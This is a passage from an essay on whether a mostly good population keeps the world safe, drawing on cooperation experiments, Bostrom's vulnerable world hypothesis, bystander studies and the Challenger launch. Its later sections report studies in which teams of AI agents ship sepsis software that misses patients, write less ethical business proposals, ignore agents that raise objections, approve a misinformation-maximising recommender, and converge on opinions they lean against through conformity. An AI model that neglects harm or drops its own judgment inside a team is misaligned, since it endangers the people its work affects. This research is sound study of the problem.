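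If any one of 1,000 people could cause the disaster, about 99.999 percent of people would have to be good for a 99 percent chance of safety. That figure is not absurd, since even someone who keeps a lost wallet is very unlikely to want a massacre. But the experiments on honesty and generosity cannot confirm it, because studies of a few hundred or even a few thousand people could easily miss the tiny minority who would. Good people can also cause the disaster by misjudging the facts, as in the unilateralist's curse, so the 37 percent chance of safety is if anything too high.

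Both calculations depend on independence, as the jury theorem does. Under the worst-act rule, if bad people cluster together, a given group is more likely to contain none of them, but a cluster may do something that none of its members could do alone.

### A resource passed between generations

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested how much the rule matters when real people make the choices. Their game is played by a series of "generations" of five players each. The first generation starts with a pool of 100 units, and each player can take up to 20. If the five take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80 percent chance of another.

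The players keep whatever they take, and later generations cannot reward or punish them. A selfish player would therefore take 20. Hauser and colleagues counted anyone who took 10 or fewer as a cooperator, because if all five players took 10, enough would remain for the pool to refill.

When players chose individually, 68 percent cooperated. Yet only four of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a pool. Two pools lasted to the third generation and none to the fourth. In most groups that exhausted the pool, only a minority had taken more than their share.

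A rough calculation shows why. If every cooperator takes exactly 10 units, one player who takes more exhausts the pool. When 68 percent of people cooperate, the chance that five randomly chosen people all cooperate is 0.68^5, or about 15 percent. The actual figure was four out of 18, or 22 percent. Some cooperators took less than 10, which left a little room for others to take more.

In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount, and everyone in the group received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

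Hauser and colleagues give two reasons for this. Three cooperators could now overrule two defectors, and conditional cooperators no longer had to fear that others would take more than they did. The share of cooperators rose from 68 to 88 percent. At 68 percent, a group of five would have had about an 81 percent chance of a cooperative majority, compared with 99 percent at 88 percent. By this estimate, most of the improvement came from the new rule, and the rest came from better behaviour.

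But the vote saved the pool only because most people were willing to give up some money for strangers who would come later. Selfish players would have voted to take everything, since only future generations benefit from restraint. In the public goods game described earlier, even selfish players would vote for everyone to contribute, because each of them would gain.

Voting still worked fairly well when restraint meant giving up more. Hauser and colleagues reduced the amount a generation could safely take, first from 50 units to 40 and then to 30, and each reduction lowered the chance of sustaining the pool by about 15 percentage points. Reducing the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of sustaining the pool by about 5 points.

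Voting failed when it did not bind everyone. In another 20 games, three of the five players had to accept the median of their own three proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues then simulated thousands of longer games by sampling at random from their players' decisions. After 15 generations, 84 percent of pools survived under full voting and 1.5 percent under partial voting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty they say had little power because it bound only some countries.

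Even the 84 percent implies that about one generation in 85 exhausts the pool under full voting. That is a large improvement, but the pool will probably still run out eventually.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the experiment with a safe limit of 40 units. They told some players the limit and others only that it lay between 30 and 50. The table shows how often a generation left enough for the pool to refill.

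| | Players knew the limit | Players knew only the range |
|---|---|---|
| Each player chose individually | 17% | 23% |
| The group voted | 88% | 85% |

Balmford and colleagues separated the effect of the voting rule from its effect on behaviour by working out what would have happened if the choices of people who had not voted had been counted as votes. Suppose five players choose 3, 6, 8, 15 and 20. Individually they take 52 units and exhaust the pool, but if they all receive the median of 8, they take 40 and it refills. In simulations for players who knew the limit, counting individual choices as votes raised the success rate only from 19 to 33 percent, while actual voting raised it to 90 percent. For players who knew only the range, counting choices as votes raised it from 8 to 56 percent, and actual voting raised it to 78 percent. So when the limit was clear, voting helped mostly by changing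 what people chose, a larger role for behaviour than in the rough calculation for the first experiment.

Balmford and colleagues paid a bonus of at most $1, so the stakes were small. People who vote for restraint when it costs them 60 cents might not do so if it meant losing their jobs.

### Reaching a target together

Under a threshold rule, unlike the worst-act rule, good people can make up for bad ones. In an experiment that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008, six students started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held less than €120 at the end, all six risked losing the money they had left.

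Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one did when it was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent. A student who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each student keeps on average €4 at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. So at the highest risk, even selfish students had a strong reason to want their group to succeed, but half of the groups still failed.

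At that risk, the group can still succeed with some free riders. If two students give nothing, the other four can reach the target by giving €30 each, which leaves them with €10 each instead of an expected €4. With three free riders, the other three would have to give everything they had. So when an outcome depends on reaching a threshold, Premise 3 can be true up to a certain number of bad people and false beyond it.

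But people can cover for free riders only if they know how much the group needs. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg. Groups of ten bought poker chips to prevent a catastrophe that would cost each player €15. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1.00 each, and each chip they bought paid €0.05 to every player in the group. When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 80 percent of groups avoided the catastrophe. Other groups knew only a range, and every total in it was equally likely to be the threshold.

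The value of an extra chip explains much of what happened. If the range is 20 chips wide and the group's total is already within it, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth €0.75 to each player, and the chip also pays each of them €0.05.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Value to all ten players | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
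|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 0% |

An expensive chip costs €1.00, so buying one is worthwhile for the group in every row, but worthwhile for the buyer only in the first. Cooperation collapsed at the point where buying was no longer in the buyer's own interest.

Selfishness may not explain this, because very little altruism should have been enough in the second row. Buying a chip there loses the buyer a net €0.20 and gives the other nine players a total of €7.20, so anyone who valued the others' money even 3 percent as much as their own should have bought it. The players may instead have doubted that the group would reach 140 chips. Below that total, an expensive chip does nothing to prevent the catastrophe and pays the whole group only €0.50, so even a perfect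 altruist would keep the euro.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning partway through a game could help a group that had started out uncertain of its target. Forty groups of six played a ten-round game like Milinski's, in which a group that missed its target lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups were told a narrower range.

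| What the group knew | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Range of $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Range narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Range narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning gave $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, or $22 per member.

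Talking can help too, mainly by encouraging people who are already willing. In another experiment on shared risks, reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication led players who were inclined to help to keep investing for longer after their group had fallen behind, but it had no effect on the real free riders.

The majority may also hand the decision to a less cooperative few. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let groups elect representatives to play such a game for them. Voters favoured selfish representatives, who gave little and left fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. The groups often avoided the loss, but they might not if every group elected someone who waited for the others to pay.

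### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Votes and thresholds can tolerate some bad people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers how technology might remove that tolerance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

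Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that governments could have banned nuclear physics and confiscated glass, but students would still have worked out how to make the bomb, and some glass would have remained. Before long, somebody would have destroyed a city, and others would have done the same.

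Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most unpopular crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

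He describes four types of vulnerability, and only one of them requires anybody to be unusually bad.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Whose motives cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A tiny minority who want destruction |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first would survive | Leaders with ordinary motives, such as fear |
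| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than expected | Ordinary people who want money or convenience |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nobody's; people proceed in good faith |

Type 1 directly challenges Premise 3. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. They might act out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them could destroy a city, civilisation could not survive, even though almost everyone else would never do such a thing.

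Making people better would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose 8,000 people would use a new weapon, but nobody knows how many users it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose also that the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Halving the number of people who would use the weapon prevents devastation only if it takes between 4,000 and 8,000 users, so it reduces the risk by about 8 percent. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5 or 10 percent.

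Bostrom also doubts that better character would help much in Type 2b. Suppose that an act saves each person a certain share of their income, and that civilisation collapses if half the world does it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 percent to tempt them, the change would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent. Character matters more in Type 2a, where a few governments decide the outcome. Two rivals that trusted each other as much as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to strike first.

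Bostrom considers four general remedies. He thinks stopping technological progress would be unrealistic and would mean giving up a great deal, but that people should delay particularly dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would offer only partial protection. That leaves far more effective policing within countries and far stronger governance between them.

To show what such policing might involve, he imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send the police. If the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover everyone for less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would have to make sure that no country opted out, since one unmonitored country could be enough for a disaster.

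This is an extreme form of the protection Altman described, in which the good majority keeps the bad minority in check. Bostrom's argument requires suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Premise 3 might then be true even of a Type 1 technology, but only if the good majority accepted constant surveillance.

### How many people could do it

One reply is that very few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and very few of those could. Bostrom's example makes the means available to everyone, while real weapons of mass destruction require materials, money and skill. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, the chance that at least one person with access would use it is about 0.1 percent when 1,000 people can make it and about 63 percent when a million can. These figures assume that people with access are as likely as anyone else to use it. Employers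 can screen out some dangerous applicants, but people who want to cause destruction may also seek out the necessary skills.

People who want mass destruction are often bad at causing it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) begins its discussion of malicious use with the 1995 attack in which members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The cult had money and trained scientists, and it had also tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people, and the cult's biological attacks killed nobody. Bostrom would probably answer that a moderately difficult technology is dangerous because groups like Aum exist. Most cities would survive if five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, but a single group of that size could kill billions if it could make a sufficiently deadly disease.

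Incompetence is also a poor safeguard if technology can supply the missing skill. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AI could help people engineer biological and chemical weapons, and that when many people have access to a powerful technology, one reckless person can be as dangerous as a malicious one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if technological progress suddenly sped up, weapons could become both more destructive and more likely to be used. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. The paper also warns that a single release of an engineered disease could kill most people on Earth unless they had prepared substantially, for example by stockpiling protective suits. If such defences left only a few people unprotected, one attacker could no longer decide the outcome for everyone.

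The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* opposes worldwide surveillance, arguing that it would make totalitarian rule more likely, including rule that nobody could ever overthrow. Another essay, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, criticises Bostrom for offering a one-size-fits-all solution. One reader called this unfair because Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance himself. Bostrom says that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and that a world government could become a single point of failure if people with a harmful ideology took control of it. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

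The risk of despotism is also a problem for Premise 3. A system that could stop any one of 8 billion people would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Far fewer people would run it than might misuse a biology kit, but a majority of good citizens might be unable to overrule them.

More limited measures avoid much of this danger. Bostrom suggests background checks in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. If such measures cut the number of people who could make a weapon from a million to 1,000, the chance that one of them would use it would fall from 63 percent to 0.1 percent. If a million people could still make it but the share willing to use it were halved, the chance would fall only to 39 percent.

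## Good people inside organisations

If only a few closely monitored companies could make DNA, everyone's safety would depend on how well those companies worked. In a large organisation, each employee does a small part of the job and may never see the whole result, so a decent person can do their part well and still contribute to a disaster.

When an organisation causes harm, it can be hard to say who was responsible, because many people contributed in different ways. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that investigators could hold individuals responsible more often than they do. He thinks the report of the commission on the September 11 attacks was a poorer guide for later officials because the commission declined to blame anyone in particular. But he accepts that the damage is often far greater than any individual's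 mistakes can account for.

Thompson also rejects a common excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, where one employee can usually replace another. But if it excused the first employee, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible.

Dividing up the work also gives employees less reason to look out for a danger if they assume that a colleague is already doing so.

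### Waiting for someone else

In an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about college life. One of the other speakers, who was actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure and asked for help. Some students thought they were the only one listening. Others thought one or four more people could hear, though those people were recordings too.

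Of the students who thought they were the only bystander, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought there was one other bystander and 31 percent of those who thought there were four others. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. The students who stayed in their rooms didn't seem indifferent. Many were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right.

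The victim needs only one person to help. If there had really been five bystanders, each with an independent 31 percent chance of helping in time, the chance of at least one helping would have been 84 percent, almost the same as with a single bystander.

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, works out when extra people make the outcome worse. Suppose everyone present is good enough to help if alone, but for each of them the burden of helping is half the value they place on the rescue. Each would therefore prefer somebody else to help.

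1. Someone who helps gets the value of the rescue minus the cost, which is half the value.
2. Someone who waits gets the full value if anybody else helps, and nothing otherwise.
3. The two options are equally good when there is a 50 percent chance that somebody else will help.

If everyone follows the same strategy, they reach a Nash equilibrium when each person helps just often enough that the chance of at least one other person helping is 50 percent. With two people, each helps half the time, so there is a 25 percent chance that neither does. With five people, each helps about 16 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 42 percent. The table compares this with a population in which only 30 percent of people would help even if they were alone.

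| People present | Chance of help if everyone is good | Chance of help if 30% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 75% | 51% |
| 5 | 58% | 58% |

Adding people to a group lowers the chance that someone helps when everyone is good, and raises it when few are good. A group of five good people is no more reliable than a group in which most people would never help, because the good people in the second group know they can't rely on others to help.

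Campos-Mercade tested this with 378 participants in Hamburg. Each had €10 and could pay €3 to give €5 to someone who had nothing. When several people could pay, one payment was enough. He classed participants who paid when deciding alone as moral, then put participants into pools of mostly moral or mostly immoral people. When moral participants again decided alone, about 85 percent paid in either kind of pool. When three people shared the decision, 60 percent of the moral participants paid in the mostly immoral pools, but only 40 percent in the mostly moral ones.

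Campos-Mercade also reanalysed 80 earlier studies of bystanders. The victim was more likely to get help from a group in 48 of them and from a single person in 32. Victims tended to fare better with a single person when more than about 80 percent of lone bystanders helped. He warns that random error alone would produce some of this pattern, since he used the same figure for lone bystanders on both sides of the comparison.

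Outside the laboratory, bystanders often help. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and reported in 2020 that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Victims were more likely to get help when more people were present. One possible reason is that people in a street can see whether anyone has stepped in, which the students in Darley and Latané's intercom experiment could not. Employees in an organisation may be more like those students, because they often have no way of knowing whether a colleague has checked something.

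### The Challenger launch

Unlike a seizure, which is obviously an emergency, a danger in an organisation may grow so gradually that people get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated and decided that the damage was small enough to tolerate and that a backup ring would hold if the first one failed, so flights continued. As they found more damage after later flights, they and their managers kept extending what they considered acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation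 of deviance. She argued that the managers were following NASA's procedures rather than knowingly gambling with people's lives, and that each decision seemed reasonable given the earlier ones.

Every safe return also seemed to confirm that the rings were good enough, but it was weak evidence. The shuttle program had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last. If the flaw had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on any flight, there would still have been a 38 percent chance of getting through those 24 without an accident.

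The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching because cold weather might stiffen the rings. NASA managers objected that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive, since the rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, and four of them then decided to recommend the launch. Thiokol's engineers had no vote, unlike the team members in the discursive dilemma, whose separate votes could launch a rocket that most of them thought unsafe. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

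Vaughan's account has no villains, but not everyone at Thiokol had come to accept the damage. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the launch, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that a failure could kill people, and he later blamed them for overruling him. It is hard to tell from a single disaster how much the gradual change in standards mattered and how much the managers gave in to pressure. Either way, people who wanted the crew to live sent them up in an unsafe shuttle.

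### The Samaritan's Curse

Boisjoly's managers might have saved the crew if they had cared more about safety. But *The Samaritan's Curse* (Basu, 2020) presents a game in which caring more does harm. You are one of two rich people who each choose A, B or C. The two choices determine both your incomes and that of a poor bystander, who has no say. The table shows your income, the other rich person's and the bystander's, in dollars.

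| | Other does A | Other does B | Other does C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You do A | 102, 102, **20** | 80, 120, **4** | 108, 108, **0** |
| You do B | 120, 80, **4** | 104, 104, **6** | 80, 102, **10** |
| You do C | 108, 108, **0** | 102, 80, **10** | 106, 106, **4** |

If both are selfish, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to do B, and the bystander gets $6. A good Samaritan then persuades them to value the bystander's income as much as their own. Each now has a reason to switch from B to C, because switching alone would cost them $2 and give the bystander $4 more. But if both switch, the bystander gets only $4. Neither will go back to B alone, because that would cost them $26 and give the bystander only $6 more, so both doing C is now the only equilibrium. If both had done A instead, the bystander would have received $20, and each of them would have had only $2 less than when both did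 B.

The example depends on a limited kind of morality, in which the players care about the bystander but not about each other. If they wanted the highest total income, both doing A would be an equilibrium, for the same reason that the best outcome is always an equilibrium among perfect altruists. The harm is also narrow, because the three people's total income rises by $2 when both players switch to C, though the only poor person among them loses.

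Mohanty and Roy (2024), in *Individual versus group morality*, study a simpler version in which players from a large population meet in pairs. The bystander gets 4 on average if nobody is moral and 8 if everyone is. In between, the average falls to a low of about 3.8 when one person in six is moral, and rises above 4 only when more than a third are. They also describe games in which the problem arises only because people can't tell whether their partner is moral. Someone who cares a great deal about the bystander may take a risk that succeeds only if their partner takes it too, and some partners won't.

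Basu doesn't claim to know how common such cases are. As a partial remedy, he suggests using laws to create new duties. He imagines 100 villagers who throw their rubbish into two ponds. The fish in a pond die if two or more people use it. With half the village using each pond, nobody can save any fish by acting differently, so he thinks nobody is doing wrong. If a law reserves one pond for rubbish, the fish in the other survive, and people soon regard polluting that pond as immoral. An organisation might do something similar by making one person responsible for a danger that was previously nobody's job.

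### Nine copies of the same model

In a human organisation, the effects of the structure are hard to separate from the effects of the people who work there. Researchers can separate them more cleanly with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor. If every member of a team is a copy of the same model, each member has the same dispositions as that model working alone.

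Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The $1,000 limit allowed treatment for only 14 patients.

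Srinivasan and colleagues had either one agent write all the software or a manager agent divide the job among eight coder agents, giving each one part. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's, or about 16 more missed cases out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

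To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete software on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than the single agent. A coder could finish its part without running the complete software, and agents that noticed a problem sometimes left it to another agent or explained it away.

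The next table shows how much each change to the team raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after controlling for whether agents tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points | Gain left after allowing for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a single agent | 24 | 4 |
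| Add a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Appoint a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Write a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Appoint a lead and write a document | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours therefore account for most of the single agent's advantage, which fits diffusion of responsibility. But the researchers didn't control how the agents behaved, so something else could have affected both the behaviour and the result. A second task was to build a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, but the same behaviours explained only about a sixth of the gap.

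An earlier study involving several of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), shows what can happen when some agents do object. Agents wrote business proposals for clients in scenarios based on cases where American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One scenario, about raising a regional bank's profits, was based on Countrywide Financial's discriminatory lending. When the agents ran on Opus 4.1, organisations served the client's business goals better than single agents did, but scored 2.9 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused the job more often, but the gap was still 2.3 points among proposals that attempted it. Human raters also judged the organisations' work less ethical, in a sample of 74 proposals.

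Agents with a broad role sometimes raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow role, such as making financial projections, did their work without raising any. The other agents often ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. In a news recommender team, one agent proposed a method that would maximise misinformation, and a second approved it even though it had written a more balanced one itself.

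The gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues found that with Opus 4.5 the gap almost disappeared for the business proposals and for a similar sepsis task, but stayed the same for the news recommender. They found no clear gap for two OpenAI models, one of which, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. The gap doesn't seem to shrink steadily as models improve, since Srinivasan and colleagues found large gaps on the sepsis task with models newer than Opus 4.5.

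### Giving someone the job

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to improve their teams. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to test the safety of the whole system. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may even make other agents less careful, because each can assume that safety is someone else's job.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap either, perhaps because each coder was still one of eight who could deal with the problem. Requiring coders to report concerns to the manager also failed. That rule only helps if somebody notices a problem, and on average agents noticed harm in only about a quarter of the ordinary teams' runs.

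In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and made one coder the safety lead. The lead had to make sure that the finished software met the safety goal, and could change any other coder's work. On the sepsis task, the combination brought teams up to the level of single agents for all five models. Having a lead made it more likely that somebody would test and fix the software. The document hardly affected testing, but it seems to have made coders more cautious in their own parts. Either measure alone gave less consistent results.

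Thompson similarly wants human organisations to appoint particular people to look for flaws in how the organisation works and to recommend or make changes, so that everyone knows in advance whom to hold responsible. These overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends and careers in it. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead was an insider. For business proposals, they instead tried an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of command but had authority over the team, and with Opus 4.1 this raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. So either arrangement can work, at least for AI agents, which have no careers to protect.

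Authority seems to matter as well as attention. Thiokol's engineers were in effect already looking out for safety and had identified the right danger, but they lacked the power to stop the launch.

### Going along with the majority

People can also fail to act on their own judgment because they go along with everyone else. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this in groups of 50 copies of the same model. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it which of two opinions each of the others supported, and asked it to choose. They found that a simple formula describes how nine different models behave:

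chance of choosing the first opinion = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))].

Here *m* is the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The table shows the results for two invented models with a *β* of 2.

| Support for the first opinion | Model with a slight leaning (*h* = 0.1) | Model with a strong leaning (*h* = 0.4) |
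|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% choose it | 83% choose it |
| 5% | 4% choose it | 12% choose it |

If both groups start with only 5 percent support for the opinion they lean towards, support in the group with the slight leaning stays near 5 percent, because about as many agents choose the opinion as already hold it. In the group with the strong leaning, support rises to 12 percent and keeps rising until most agents hold the opinion.

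De Marzo and colleagues tested 100 pairs of opinions. They estimate that a group could get stuck on the opinion it leans against for more than 60 percent of the pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with Google's Gemini model and about 30 percent with OpenAI's model. For example, groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly divided always came to favour gender self-identification over biological sex classification. When 45 of the 50 started out favouring biological sex classification, almost every group kept that view. But the groups always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, however few agents supported it at first.

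A temporary minority can sometimes cause lasting change. In some cases, adding fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to change a group's opinion, and the group kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. In such cases, a few bad actors could do damage even under something close to majority rule, which makes Premise 3 less secure. But the agents had no memory and gave no reasons, and people who can argue their case might recover more easily.

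The size of a group can also affect what it chooses. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated agents that met in pairs and scored points for choosing the same word. Groups sometimes settled on a word that their members had initially disfavoured. With one model and one pair of words, this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more. As groups grew, they became more likely to settle on one particular word, until the result was practically certain at two agents in one case and around 10,000 in another. Choosing a word is harmless, but the result suggests that testing a small group may not reveal how a large one will behave.

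### From AI teams to people

Human teams might do better than the AI teams did in some respects. Nine copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots, whereas a human team may include someone like Boisjoly who notices what the others miss. Colleagues in an office can talk to one another, but the coders in the basic sepsis team couldn't. Developers also train AI agents to follow instructions closely, although Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that goes beyond it can cause harm. However, people can lose their jobs for raising a concern, a risk the agents didn't face.

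We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how much worse people behave in organisations than alone. Even among AI models, the gap on a single task ranged from 1 to 59 points. The experiments do count against the guarantee reading of Premise 2, because agents that would have protected far more patients alone failed to do so as a team, although their goals were no different. The evidence for people is more mixed, since the camera footage shows that groups of strangers usually help when they can see that somebody needs it.

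The remedies may be easier to test on people than the gap itself is. A hospital that regularly sets up teams to design new procedures could give a randomly chosen half of those teams a named safety lead each, with the power to halt the work. It could then compare how many dangerous mistakes the two groups catch before a procedure reaches patients.

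## Rivalry between well-meaning groups, and global risks

Nobody is in charge of rival governments the way a hospital is in charge of its teams, so nobody can give someone the power to halt a dangerous project across all of them. A government that means well also has no simple way to prove it. If it arms because it fears an attack, its neighbours see the weapons but not the fear, so they may arm too. Each then has more to fear, though none wanted a war. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

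### Restraint between strangers

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to arm, with these payoffs.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| You show restraint | 4, 4 | −20, 3 |
| You arm | 3, −20 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game in which being caught unarmed is a disaster. Suppose that good rivals always show restraint and bad ones always arm, and that your rival is good with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth

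4*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 24*p* − 20,

and arming is worth 3*p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above 20/21, or about 95 percent. If nine governments in ten are good and that is all anyone knows, every good government should arm. When two of them face each other, both get 0 instead of 4.

Good rivals don't always show restraint, because they have doubts too. Suppose every government is good, but they differ in how sure they are that their rival is good. Three percent are 94 percent sure, 30 percent are 97 percent sure, and 67 percent are 99 percent sure. They all know these proportions.

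1. The governments that are 94 percent sure arm, because they are below the threshold.
2. A government that is 97 percent sure knows that even a good rival has a 3 percent chance of being in the first group. The chance that its rival shows restraint is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94 percent, so it arms too.
3. A government that is 99 percent sure can now count on restraint only from a good rival that is equally confident. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.67, or 66 percent, so it arms as well.

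Without the most doubtful 3 percent, all of them could have shown restraint. In 2004, the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström proved more generally that a small chance that a rival would arm regardless can make an arms race certain, even if each side almost certainly prefers peace. They also found that talking beforehand can bring the probability of a race close to zero if the chance of such a rival is small enough.

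Caring about the people on the other side helps a good deal. A government that valued a rival's citizens equally with its own would show restraint if it thought the rival had more than about a 40 percent chance of doing the same, because it would also see arming against a restrained rival as a disaster. But few governments would accept a 50 percent risk of leaving their own people defenceless, and few voters would approve if they did.

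Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If strong fortifications reduced the loss from being caught unarmed from 20 to 2, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 67 percent likely to show restraint too. If everyone can tell a fortress from a bomber, a peaceful government can show its intentions by building only fortresses.

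### A race to build AI

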